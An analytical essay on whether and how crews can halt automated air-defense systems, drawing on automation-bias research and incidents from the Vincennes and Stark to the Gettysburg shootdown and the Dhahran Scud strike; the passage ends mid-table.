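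Patriot operators on deployment typically work for 12 to 24 hours at a stretch, according to the same interviews. They rarely do such long watches at home, so they have little chance to practice staying alert that long before they deploy. More experienced soldiers told Drzymala and colleagues that crews rely more on the automation as their attention fades over a long shift. Psychologists have known that attention fades this way since the 1940s, when Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. The volunteers began to miss more of the jumps within the first half hour.

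The crews at Al Udeid had warning, which most crews on watch do not. According to Caine, American forces had seen signs since that morning that an attack was coming, and at sunset the crews received orders to point their launchers north. They were tense, but they did not have to stay alert through weeks of inactivity to be ready for a two-minute window. The engagement shows that a young crew can use a short window when they know roughly when and where to look. It is much weaker evidence about whether a crew can halt fire in that time, because their task was to fire and Caine mentioned no shot that anyone needed to stop.

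### The Army's way and the Navy's way

If supervision fails partly because of training and habit, two services with similar machines but different habits should get different results. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis.

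Aegis and Patriot give their crews similar choices between manual and automatic identification, and between semi-automatic and automatic fire. But an Aegis crew can separately switch on automatic IFF challenges, automatic identification and automatic removal of tracks that look like clutter, while Patriot has a single mode for automatic identification.

The Army and Navy used these choices differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and the crews' culture favored "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify an aircraft, and they may do it manually even when the system could do it automatically. Navy training material from 1991 warns that IFF equipment may not be working and describes learning the system as a continuing task.

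But the Navy's approach has failed too. In 1988 the Aegis cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The system correctly showed a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian boats at the time, reported a descending military one. Kahn and colleagues conclude that either approach risks disaster. A month after they published, another Aegis cruiser, the *Gettysburg*, shot down an American jet.

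The comparison can't show which approach is safer, because the two services face different targets in different places, and nobody has counted how many doubtful tracks each handled correctly. The handful of disasters on each side is too few to tell us much about rates. But the comparison does show that a skeptical crew isn't enough to prevent mistakes. The same Navy manual that warns about faulty IFF tells crews to assume an aircraft is an enemy if it gives no correct reply and time is short. A sailor who follows that advice isn't trusting the machine too much, but could still fire on a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

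Having a person approve each shot isn't enough either. According to Kahn and colleagues, in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was only in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed an engagement on a wrongly identified track. Bode and Watts argue that when a system works at machine speed, the power to approve a shot can shrink in practice to a brief chance to veto it. They think human control is meaningful only if operators understand how the system selects targets and what its weaknesses are, know what is happening around them, and can question the machine's choice. Few crews could do all of this in 11 seconds unless they had done most of it beforehand.

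### What the experiments measured

Controlled experiments avoid some problems of case studies because the researchers know the right answer and can count the errors. The experiment closest to air defense is in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). In May 2025, the researchers gave an aircraft identification task to 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets' results with those of 702 university-educated people of similar age from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

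Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wing tip and tail. After five practice rounds, they judged ten more aircraft, with parts of each picture hidden and either 10 or 7 seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could keep or change their first answer. The researchers described the adviser as either thoroughly tested or still in training, and varied at random whether the advice was right.

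The cadets changed their answer in 14 percent of the rounds with advice, and the civilians in 23 percent. Both groups were most likely to change it when the advice came from an AI system that the researchers had described as thoroughly tested. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust in AI was better calibrated, and suggest that their education may be the reason.

A simpler explanation for at least part of the gap, and perhaps most of it, is that the cadets were better at recognizing aircraft. In the practice rounds they identified 77 percent correctly and the civilians 52 percent, when guessing would have given about 50. Someone who is nearly guessing has more reason to take advice and change an answer than someone who is usually right. If this explains the gap, the way to make people resist bad advice may be to make them good at the underlying task.

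The time limits were close to the 11 seconds in the fast-missile example, but the experiment was otherwise easier than a real engagement. Participants formed their own view before they heard the advice, whereas a Patriot crew usually sees the computer's label first. They hadn't been sitting at a screen for 12 hours, and nothing would fire if they did nothing. The experiment measured how people weigh advice. It did not test whether they would notice a bad track in time to stop an automatic system from shooting at it.

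Professionals doing their own jobs seem to resist machine advice better than paid online workers do. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not, and traces much of the difference to who took part. Many of the studies that found the bias used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing work that matched their jobs found much weaker evidence of it, or none. This is no reason to relax about air defense, because Patriot crews in 2003 were also professionals doing their own job, and they had far less time than most experts get.

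In a 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues, Lyell and Coiera reported that people make more automation bias errors when automation is constantly accurate than when its accuracy varies. As engineers improve a system's identification of tracks, wrong shots should become rarer and crews should need to halt the system less often, but they may find each remaining mistake harder to catch.

### Replacing the halt with limits set in advance

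Some people conclude that if nobody can use a halt in time, limits that commanders set beforehand should replace it. Officers can discuss a limit for hours, consult the air force about its flight plans and test the limit in simulation, all before an engagement begins. Iron Dome's map of defended places is a limit of this kind, as are the speed, height and direction that an Aegis crew enters before allowing automatic fire. The argument seems right for a salvo of missiles at 1,000 meters per second, because a supervisor with a couple of seconds for each track adds very little compared with a good rule about where and at what the system may fire.

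But limits also fail, and nobody notices when they do. The British inquiry found that Patriot's criteria for recognizing radar-hunting missiles covered the many types available around the world, when they could have covered only the ones Iraq was known to have. The Tornado met those criteria, and narrower ones might have saved it. But criteria can also be too narrow. Bode and Watts point out that a system may fail to recognize a missile that flies a little slower than expected or arrives from a different angle. Somebody would have written that wrong halt into the software months earlier, and it would recur with every such missile until somebody changed the software.

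A halt that comes too late for one target can still prevent the next mistake. If a battery fires at something that isn't there, the crew may realize it a minute later and stop the battery before it fires wrongly again. More than a week passed between the two fatal Patriot shootdowns of 2003, which was ample time to halt automatic fire across the whole force. Removing the halt would give up this protection for no clear benefit, since people who are too slow to halt fire against a fast missile will seldom stop the battery from engaging a real one by mistake.

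The two can also work together, because a limit can give a person time to decide. Friendly aircraft usually fly much more slowly than the missiles that leave no time to think. In the worked example, a track moving at 250 meters per second would give the crew about 80 seconds. A commander could let the system fire at once at anything faster than, say, 500 meters per second, and make it wait 30 seconds before firing at anything slower. The crew would then have time to query the tracks most likely to be friendly, and usually time for a second shot if the target turned out to be hostile. The delay wouldn't help with a false track, because a radar fault can give it any speed. An enemy who learned about the delay might also exploit it by using slower missiles.

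### Making a rarely used halt easier

The opposite conclusion is that halting should be as easy as possible because crews seldom halt an attack and are out of practice. This is partly right, since an operator who already doubts a track shouldn't have to search through menus. If a better control saves two seconds, that is nearly a fifth of the time available against the fast missile.

Pressing the button is rarely the slow part, though. In the cases that worry Hawley, the crew believed the computer's missile label and did not want to stop anything, so a better button would not have helped. A display that showed why the computer had labeled the track a missile, and how close it had come to labeling it an aircraft, might have given them a reason to doubt the label.

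Fear of blame might also keep a crew from acting on its doubts. According to research that Kahn and colleagues cite, people tend to blame harmful action more than harmful inaction. In automatic mode, stopping the system is an action, so an operator who does it may expect the blame if the track was a real missile. An easier control doesn't remove that fear, but a commander could reduce it by promising in advance not to punish a halt made in good faith.

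If making a halt "easier" means that a crew needs less evidence to stop the defense, it could do serious harm, especially during a mass attack. A frightened crew with only one button might stop everything when only one track is in doubt. It makes more sense to give the single-target halt the quickest control, and to keep the control that stops the whole battery simple but separate, so that nobody presses it by accident.

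Crews that seldom use a halt mainly need practice. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended training Patriot crews on confusing scenarios that include events they haven't been briefed on. Drzymala and colleagues recommended teaching operators why the system behaves as it does, since most already know which buttons to press. Both would help a crew recognize the rare track that calls for a halt. Simulators can't provide all of this training, because the situations that require skilled intervention are the hardest to reproduce, and exercises don't match the monotony of a real watch.

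The Army also considered adding people. In 2006 it tested a larger command team, which resembled the combat information center of an Aegis ship and was meant to replace the two people in a van who decide when to fire. A bigger team is more likely to include someone who knows that a friendly jet is due on that route, but that person still has to speak up and the others have to listen. Hawley noted that the Army first had to show that the team could make better decisions without taking too long.

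## Shootdowns of friendly and civilian aircraft

A bigger team helps only if its members speak up and someone listens. Early on 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser *Gettysburg* had a whole team on watch in its combat information center, and an admiral's staff was following the same battle from the carrier *Harry S. Truman*. The cruiser still fired two missiles at American jets coming in to land on the carrier. One destroyed an F/A-18 Super Hornet, whose two crew members ejected just in time, and the other narrowly missed a second Super Hornet.

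The Navy released its investigation a year later, with many passages blacked out. It raises questions that also apply to older shootdowns: what mode the system was in, who could have stopped it, what they knew, how long they had, and whether making the system easier to halt would have helped.

### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

The *Truman* and its escorts were in the Red Sea to fight the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen that had been firing drones and missiles at ships. The cruiser *Gettysburg* directed the group's air defense, but its crew had little experience working with the group. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025), the cruiser had operated with the other ships on only seven of the previous 45 days, and a shortage of refueling ships had cut a planned 10-day joint exercise to two days. Its officers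 took no part in planning that night's air strikes on Yemen, and several people on watch did not know when the jets would leave or how they would return.

The equipment that should have identified the jets was also failing. Link 16, the data network over which jets report their position and identity, had been unreliable for weeks and went down for about three hours that evening, Marine Corps Times reports. The cruiser's IFF equipment failed on and off. Because a helicopter was landing on the ship, the crew had reduced the main radar's coverage until shortly before the shots. The radar plane overhead also had a fault.

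The watch had also just changed. According to The Washington Times (2025), the new operators did not know about the IFF fault, so the jets' silence looked suspicious to them. They also believed every friendly aircraft had landed. The two jets appeared on their screens as "unknown", and the team took them for anti-ship cruise missiles.

In Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, described further failures. He wrote before the Navy released its findings and relied on people he did not name. According to Eyer, the ship's missile system automatically challenges a target before any launch and will not fire if it receives a valid military IFF reply. This check can halt an attack on a single target without anyone noticing a mistake. It did not protect the jets because the software sometimes held up IFF messages before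 they reached the rest of the system. Eyer also says that one operator received a valid reply from the jet before the helicopter landed, and that another recognized the jet from its radar emissions. The second operator reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the report got stuck in the computer.

The Navy has since supported part of this account. In TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, one Navy officer said the IFF problem was not confined to cruisers, and another said the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. The Aviationist's remark that no mechanical failure contributed is hard to reconcile with these statements or with its own list of faults. Eyer's claims about individual operators still rest on his unnamed sources.

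The captain decided to fire, rather than the system firing in automatic mode while the crew stayed passive, and investigators called his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent". The crew had mistakenly believed the identities on their screens. According to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025), investigators also blamed people throughout the chain of command for missing warning signs, keeping quiet about their concerns and relying too much on the ship's technology.

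The *Gettysburg* fired both missiles between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. Universal Time. The crew of the first jet, which had been refueling other aircraft, saw the launch and assumed the missile was aimed at a drone until it turned toward them. A source told Fox News that the crew were about 10 miles from the carrier and ejected about three seconds before the missile hit. The crew of the second jet saw the explosion and then another missile heading toward them. The pilot switched on the afterburners, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind. The cruiser had also targeted a third Super Hornet but never fired at it.

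#### The people who could have stopped it

The admiral's staff on the *Truman* could have overruled the cruiser at any time. Under what the Navy calls "command by negation", a subordinate such as the cruiser's captain acts without asking, and the admiral's staff step in only to stop an action. A shot therefore goes ahead if the staff say nothing, just as it does in automatic mode if the operator does nothing.

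At 11:25 the group's legal officer noticed friendly markings on a track that the ships had been treating as a missile. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes, the battle watch captain, who ran the watch on the admiral's behalf, gave no order to break off the engagement, hold fire or cease fire. TWZ reports that others called for the cruiser to cease fire, but its crew ignored or did not hear them. Eyer says a woman on the carrier announced on the air defense circuit that the jet was friendly, but not forcefully enough to get through the noise.

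Most of those five minutes came too late to save the second jet. The cruiser had launched both missiles within two minutes. If the cruiser was about as far from the first jet as the carrier was, an interceptor averaging 900 meters per second would have reached the jet in roughly 20 seconds. To save the first jet, anyone who learned of the mistake from that launch had only that long to get a "hold fire" order to the cruiser and have its crew act on it. They had perhaps a minute to prevent the next launch and protect the second jet. The rest of the delay mattered mainly to the third jet and any other friendly aircraft still in the air.

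Investigators found that people on watch across the group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident", according to a passage quoted in Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). They also found that the admiral should have stopped the *Gettysburg* from firing at the second jet. The first finding is more convincing for the period before the launches, when someone who knew about the IFF fault or the landing schedule could have spoken up. A minute is very little time for an admiral to learn what has happened, work out which ship is responsible and give an order.

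#### Why the second missile missed

Accounts of the second missile differ, and none establishes why it missed. The jet's crew said its motor faded and burned out as it followed them, and that it passed behind them and exploded in the water. The Washington Times writes that the missile "deactivated before impact" but doesn't explain how or say whether someone deactivated it. Two days after the shootdown, Fox News reported that the Navy was looking into whether the *Gettysburg* had switched off the missile's guidance.

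SM-2 missiles like this one use up their fuel early and coast for the rest of the flight, so a burned-out motor alone doesn't explain the miss. A coasting missile can still hit its target, but it loses speed whenever it turns, and an accelerating jet might just outrun it. Switching off the guidance could also have caused the miss. Most versions of the SM-2 home in on the reflection of a radar beam that the ship points at the target, and they can't track the target without that beam.

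The available evidence tends to suggest that nobody on the cruiser cut the guidance of the missile fired at the second jet, which would have been the night's only successful halt. In the passages that the Navy made public, investigators criticized the admiral for failing to stop the second shot and did not credit anyone with making it miss. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) calls the event a "near miss". The missile's explosion in the water also suggests that nobody commanded it to destroy itself in flight. A cut in guidance remains possible, but the second jet's escape is poor evidence that a crew can halt an attack after launch.

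#### Whether an easier halt would have helped

Eyer thinks the admiral or the battle watch captain could have halted the *Gettysburg* "with a word". An easier way to halt the ship would not have saved the first jet, because the captain believed a missile was about to hit his ships and did not want to stop.

The second jet is different because several people knew by then that something was wrong. It might have helped if any "cease fire" call on the air defense circuit had automatically barred new launches until the captain reconfirmed the target. But the Houthis had been attacking that night, and a real missile might have arrived during the pause. Investigators instead emphasized "forceful backup", the Navy's term for correcting a colleague's mistake and persisting until they respond. Training can encourage this, but it is hard to rely on when a junior sailor has only a minute to contradict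 a captain.

Making the cruiser harder to halt would have made things worse. Warnings from the pilots and from people on the carrier already had trouble getting through, and they would have had to pass through one more person if the admiral had been the only one who could stop the cruiser.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot units carried out 11 engagements, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. In both engagements of friendly aircraft, the computer misidentified a jet, but the failure to halt the engagement was different each time.

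The British Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait on 22 March when the system misidentified it as a radar-hunting missile. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only through another battery. They lacked the headquarters' wider picture of the airspace. The Tornado did not answer the IFF challenge, and the battery crew fired in what they believed was self-defense.

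In the Tornado shootdown, too, a person made the decision to fire, and the crew could have prevented the shot by doing nothing. According to the British inquiry, if the crew had delayed, the Tornado's path would have changed and the system would probably have classified it differently. Making the system easier to halt would not have helped, because the crew only had to wait. They needed a reason to do so, which they might have had with a working link to headquarters.

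Two days later, the pilot of an American F-16 received a cockpit warning that a radar had locked on to the jet. The radar belonged to a Patriot battery, but the pilot thought it was an enemy radar and fired a missile that damaged it. Nobody was hurt. The pilot had in effect halted the battery by attacking it. Others may do the same if they cannot call off a defense that is aiming at them.

On 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down a U.S. Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot. The computer had labeled the track a ballistic missile. The track may have been false, caused by interference between Patriot radars working close together, in which case the jet happened to be in the interceptor's path.

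This time a halt was already in force, because the battery's launchers were on standby after the Tornado's loss. When the ballistic missile appeared on the screen, an officer ordered the launchers back to ready, apparently to prepare for an engagement. But the system was still in automatic mode, so the order caused it to fire as soon as a launcher was available.

Standby stopped everything, so the officer could not prepare the battery to fire without also removing the protection from the doubtful track. A halt on that track alone would have let the crew ready the launchers and still check the track again.

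Two of the 11 engagements were mistakes, a rate of about 18 percent. Aircraft flew roughly 41,000 sorties in the first 30 days, so there was about one mistaken shootdown for every 20,000 flights. The rate per flight describes the risk to a pilot on a single flight, but the rate per engagement is more useful for thinking about halts, because a crew halts an engagement. Halts had to be selective to be worth using, since a crew that stopped one of the 11 engagements at random would have had a 2 in 11 chance of saving a friendly aircraft and a 9 in 11 chance of leaving a real missile to another battery or to nobody.

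Firing rules could have differed by label. All nine correct engagements in that campaign were against ballistic missiles, so a rule that made crews wait before firing at anything labeled a radar-hunting missile would have saved the Tornado without delaying any correct engagement. Commanders could not have known this in advance, and the same rule would have been dangerous against an enemy with many radar-hunting missiles. It also would not have saved the F/A-18, which was labeled a ballistic missile, the label that was usually right.

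### Two airliners

Two of the deadliest mistakes by air defenses happened because people decided to fire, and automation was not the direct cause. They show how a halt can fail even when automation adds no time pressure.

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 about seven minutes after it took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. The captain, Will Rogers, had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning that the aircraft might be a threat and deciding to fire, far longer than most Patriot crews get. The ship broadcast repeated warnings, but most went out on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive. One officer said that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and Rogers acknowledged this. He held fire past the distance at which he had first planned to shoot, then turned the key that freed the ship's missiles.

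The crew may also have been talking about two different aircraft. According to one later explanation, Rogers asked about the airliner by its original track number after the ships' data network had reassigned that number to a distant American plane, which was descending. If so, he received an accurate answer about the wrong aircraft. A halt order would have been vulnerable to the same confusion.

David Carlson, who commanded the nearby frigate *Sides*, saw that the aircraft was climbing and also doubted that it was a threat. He did not intervene, and later explained that he had assumed an Aegis cruiser must have information he lacked. Carlson had no authority over the *Vincennes*, but he could have radioed it. His silence resembles that of the people around the *Gettysburg* 36 years later, and making the defenses easier to halt from aboard the *Vincennes* would not have changed it.

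On 8 January 2020, an Iranian air defense unit near Tehran fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 and killed all 176 people on board. Iran had attacked American bases in Iraq a few hours earlier and expected a response, but had not closed its airspace to airliners. According to Iran's accident report, the crew had moved the launcher and failed to realign it, so its display showed the airliner's direction wrong by more than 100 degrees. The operator tried to contact the command center, got no answer and fired without the approval that the rules required. An Iranian general said the operator had 10 seconds to decide. Canadian investigators found no evidence that anyone had planned the attack, but complained that Iran had not supported much of its account with evidence.

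If that account is right, the unit was already under a halt, since it could not lawfully fire without permission, but the halt depended on the operator obeying that rule. A lock that only headquarters could release would have prevented the launch. It would also have left the unit defenseless whenever communications failed, and an attacker would have good reason to disrupt them. The two missiles were about half a minute apart. As with the *Gettysburg*, people had a short time to prevent a second shot after the first mistake, but nobody did.

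Closing the airspace would have been the surest protection. It would have left the air defenses free to fire, and grounding the airliner for a few hours would have been a much smaller sacrifice than a long halt to the defenses during an expected attack.

### Kuwait, March 2026

The evidence suggests that the loss of three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait was not a major failure of automated air defense. It happened on 2 March 2026, the third day of the American war with Iran, during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. In *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), U.S. Central Command (CENTCOM), which directs American operations in the Middle East, blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses" but did not name the weapon. It reported that all six crew members had ejected safely.

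A Kuwaiti fighter probably shot down the three US F-15Es. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites people familiar with the matter who believed that at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 was responsible. The Wall Street Journal heard the same from three people who knew of the initial reports, according to The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026). The two accounts may share sources, but TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* argues that video of the incident fits fairly small missiles fired from behind, which suggests another aircraft more than a ground battery. Heat-seeking missiles would also explain why the crews might have had no warning.

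No official finding has confirmed this. In September, Valduga (2026) reported in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* that the Congressional Research Service listed the three jets as friendly-fire losses, which confirms the mistake but doesn't identify the weapon. If a fighter shot them down, a pilot chose the targets and fired the missiles. The case would then provide almost no evidence on whether automated defenses should be harder to halt, and it should not be added to Patriot's record merely because the official statement used the words "air defenses".

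The same goes for the American F-16 that crashed near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports CENTCOM's preliminary assessment that another American aircraft targeted it by mistake. But the case does show a further danger, which is that a country could mistake its own wrong shot for an enemy attack and retaliate for something the enemy never did. American officials first treated an Iranian missile as the likely cause of the crash, and *US Says F-16 Fighter Downed Near Strait of Hormuz* (Lee, 2026) notes that this may have added to the pressure on President Trump to respond with force.

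### How the halts failed

A halt can fail because there is no means of halting, because nobody uses it, or because it comes too late. Some of these incidents involved more than one failure, so classifying each shot separately is clearer.

| Shot | What launched the weapon | Time to halt it | How the halt failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Gettysburg*, first missile | The captain's decision | Enough before launch, according to investigators; roughly 20 seconds after it | Available but unused before launch; too late afterward |
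| *Gettysburg*, second missile | The captain's decision | Perhaps a minute after the first launch | Available but unused by the admiral's staff; other people's calls did not get through |
| Patriot, Tornado | The crew's decision | About a minute, or less than 10 seconds by Hawley's estimate | Available but unused |
| Patriot, F/A-18 | Automatic mode, once the launchers were ready | Almost none after the order to ready them | In force, then lifted; after that, too late |
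| Iran Air 655 | The captain's decision | About 3 minutes 40 seconds | Available but unused |
| Flight 752, first missile | The operator's decision | 10 seconds, according to an Iranian general | In force as a rule, but the operator broke it |
| Flight 752, second missile | The operator's decision | About half a minute after the first | Available but unused |
| Kuwait, three F-15Es | Probably a fighter pilot's decision | Unknown | Too little evidence to sort |

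No shot in the table clearly belongs under "no halt available". The F/A-18 of 2003 comes closest, because nobody had a realistic chance to intervene after the order to ready the launchers, but a person had lifted a working halt moments earlier. The people in the aircraft had no halt. The Super Hornet crews could see the missiles coming and knew that the crew of the *Gettysburg* was making a mistake, but they could only ask the ship's crew to stop.

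In most of these failures, someone could have halted the engagement but did not, and the time available does not explain this well. Rogers had more than three minutes and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had at most one, yet both fired because they believed they were under attack. More time helps only if it brings new information, as it probably would have for the Patriot crew when the Tornado changed course.

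An easier halt would be most useful before a repeat shot. Before the first missile is fired, the people in charge usually believe the misidentification and see no reason to stop. Afterward, a pilot's radio call or wreckage in an unexpected place may reveal the mistake, and the next shot may still be half a minute or a minute away. Requiring the crew to check again before firing at a second, similar track might have prevented the near miss on the second Super Hornet. But against a salvo of real missiles, the same pause could let one through.

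The table leaves out the mistakes that people caught. When an operator recognizes a friendly track and stops the shot, there is no wreck and usually no public inquiry. The third Super Hornet, which the *Gettysburg* targeted but did not fire at, is a rare known case of an avoided shootdown, though the public record does not explain what saved it. The cases in the table therefore show how halts fail but not how often they work. They also cannot show how much harm an easy halt does, because the defense fired in every case.

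## Attacks that got through defenses that were off or held fire

Assessing the harm of a wrong halt requires looking at attacks that reached people while a defense was idle. Four of the best-documented cases, from 1987 to 2024, killed 72 people. No one ordered the defense to stop while any of these attacks was on its way. A rule that made halts harder might have saved one of the two warships, but would not have saved the soldiers on land.

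### Tower 22

The attack that killed three soldiers at Tower 22 in January 2024 at first seemed to have got through because troops wrongly held fire. The day after the attack, two American officials said that troops had mistaken the drone for an American one returning to base and so had not immediately used their air defenses, according to The New York Times' *Mix-Up preceded deadly drone strike in Jordan, U.S. officials say*.

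The Army's investigation found instead that the base had no weapon that could shoot down a drone, only electronic systems meant to disable drones or push them off course. Four months earlier, the Army's headquarters for the Middle East had refused the base a system that could shoot drones down, because only one was available and troops in the United States needed it to prepare for deployment. The Washington Post (2025) obtained the investigation report, although the Army withheld over half of its more than 4,500 pages.

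Gopalaswamy and Dant are right that nobody fired an interceptor, but the base probably had none. The Intercept (2024) cited a news report that the base had Coyotes, which are small interceptor missiles, but noted that the Army had not confirmed it. A week after the attack, Horton, Nakashima and Oakford reported in *Drone that killed U.S. troops in Jordan probably went undetected* that the military's first assessment had found no such weapon there.

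The friendly drone contributed by distracting the night crew. At 5:30 a.m. they were watching it come in to land and had pointed the base's best camera at it. A minute later an unknown object appeared on the radar, approaching from the south, but nobody assessed it as a threat. Crew members later described seeing two objects that they took for birds or thought too distant to worry about. At 5:35 the attacking drone hit the living quarters, where most of the base was asleep. It wounded more than 70 people, well above the early counts.

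Four minutes was enough to order everyone to take cover, and perhaps to try jamming the drone. An enlisted soldier rather than an officer was in charge of the shift, and investigators found that the crew "did not feel fully empowered to make important decisions". Making the defense harder to halt would not have helped, because nobody halted it. The crew needed a weapon, a better radar and clearer permission to act.

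According to The Washington Post, the militants may have timed their drone to arrive during the landing, when the base was less able to detect incoming threats. The same tactic would work against any defense that regularly pauses for returning aircraft, if an enemy can learn when it pauses.

### The frigate *Stark*

On the evening of 17 May 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, an Iraqi fighter fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the American frigate *Stark* in the Persian Gulf. The United States was not at war with Iraq. The frigate did not fire in its own defense, and the attack killed 37 of its crew.

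Captain Glenn Brindel told reporters that he normally kept the ship's Phalanx gun in manual because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile (Los Angeles Times, *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*). He had restricted a defense to avoid firing at the wrong target, and the ship was then attacked.

But the formal investigation of 1987, which the U.S. Navy (2018) released with its opinions blacked out, found that Phalanx was in standby, not manual, during the entire attack. Officials quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning* could not understand why the gun had sounded no alarm, as it should have done in manual, and suspected a fault. The gun may have been silent because it was in standby and not searching for targets.

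The crew had more time than most of the Patriot crews in Iraq, tracking the fighter for about eight minutes before the first missile hit. When the fighter was 43 nautical miles away, a sailor asked to radio a warning, and the officer running the watch answered, "No, wait". At about 9:05 p.m. the fighter turned toward the ship from 32.5 nautical miles away, inside the Exocet's nominal range of 38, and nobody noticed the turn for two minutes. The sailor responsible for operating Phalanx had left for the toilet at 8:50 and had not come back, and the weapons control officer's seat was empty. The rules of engagement did not prevent the crew from defending the ship. The captain had a duty to take all possible measures to protect it, and the Navy had told its ships that it did not intend "to absorb a first attack".

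A rule requiring the captain's permission to take Phalanx out of automatic would not have helped, because the captain's own policy was to keep it out of automatic. A rule against ever taking it out of automatic might have helped, but only if the gun had worked and had a clear line of fire. A badly connected wire had occasionally made it fail one of its tests, and the crew had not fired it for practice since March. The missiles came from about 30 degrees to the left of the bow, the gun was near the stern, and the ship never turned to give it a clear shot. The investigating admiral still judged that the ship's weapons could have defended it if the crew had used them properly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*.

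Tying the gun's mode to the situation would have been more useful. The crew could have kept Phalanx in manual on a quiet patrol. Once a fighter that could carry Exocets came within the missiles' range, they could have had the gun pointing toward it and switched to automatic. This would have protected passing helicopters for most of the patrol, but it would still have depended on someone noticing how close the fighter was.

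The Navy changed its rules of engagement after the attack on the *Stark*. Less than 14 months later, the *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655. A captain in those waters who remembered the *Stark* had an obvious reason not to wait too long to fire, though the order of events doesn't prove that the first disaster led to the second.

### The corvette *Hanit*

On 14 July 2006, two days into its war with Israel, the Lebanese armed movement Hezbollah fired a radar-guided C-802 missile that struck the Israeli corvette *Hanit* off Beirut and killed four sailors. A naval inquiry led by Nir Maor found that an officer had switched off the ship's Barak missile defense about an hour earlier without telling the captain, The Jerusalem Post reported.

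Barak was working and could have tracked and intercepted the missile. Opall-Rome reports in *Israel Navy Faults Humans, Not Technology, for Ship Attack* that the ship's Phalanx gun and decoy launchers also worked but were in standby, as was the equipment for detecting incoming missiles. Most of the crew were at a Sabbath dinner. One radar had a fault that shortened its range, but the ship was less than 10 miles from the coast, so the radar would still have detected the missile if the crew had operated it properly.

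The officers aboard did not think they needed protection. Military intelligence had told the navy in 2003 that Hezbollah might have such missiles, but the warning never reached the people planning the patrol. When one officer raised the possibility on the morning of the attack, senior officers called it "imaginary and groundless". According to Greenberg's *Ship crew didn't realize missile threat*, the navy's chief, David Ben Bashat, said the officer who switched systems off did so because of this belief.

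This is the strongest case for making a system-wide halt harder. If the officer had needed the captain's key or approval, the captain would at least have known that the ship was unprotected. But the captain might well have approved the halt, because the navy generally believed there was no missile threat. A rule requiring Barak to stay on within missile range of a hostile coast would have been safer, but whoever wrote it would have had to believe that the threat existed.

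Ben Bashat argued that the missile would have hit anyway. Crews on two other ships had detected it and mistaken it for Israeli jets returning from Lebanon. He had an interest in making this argument, since the inquiry had found that the navy should have prevented the deaths, but it has some merit. If a person on the *Hanit* had needed to approve the shot, that person could have made the same mistake and let the missile through. In automatic mode, Barak might have fired in time, but it might also have fired at Israeli jets in the same airspace.

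Both navies punished the people responsible. The Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers* reported that Brindel and the *Stark*'s weapons officer received reprimands and left the service. The Israeli navy removed the officer who had switched off Barak and barred him from serving on its ships, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Halutz wont oust Navy officers*. Even without a new rule, an officer who knows of these cases has a strong personal reason to leave a defense on.

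### Dhahran, where a minute's halt would have helped

On 25 February 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery guarding the nearby air base was running and had permission to fire, but it never engaged the Scud because a software fault had made its radar search the wrong part of the sky. The fault had the same effect as a halt order, but nobody had given one and the crew could not tell that the battery was disabled.

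GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) explains the fault. After detecting a possible Scud, the computer predicted where it would be a moment later and ignored radar returns from outside that area, called the range gate. The prediction depended on the time since the battery had started up, which the computer counted in tenths of a second. It had to convert this count into seconds, but its 24-bit memory registers could not hold the result exactly, so the clock lost about a ten-millionth of a second with each tick.

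The lost time added up for as long as the battery ran:

| Time since restart | Clock error | Shift in the search area |
|---|---|---|
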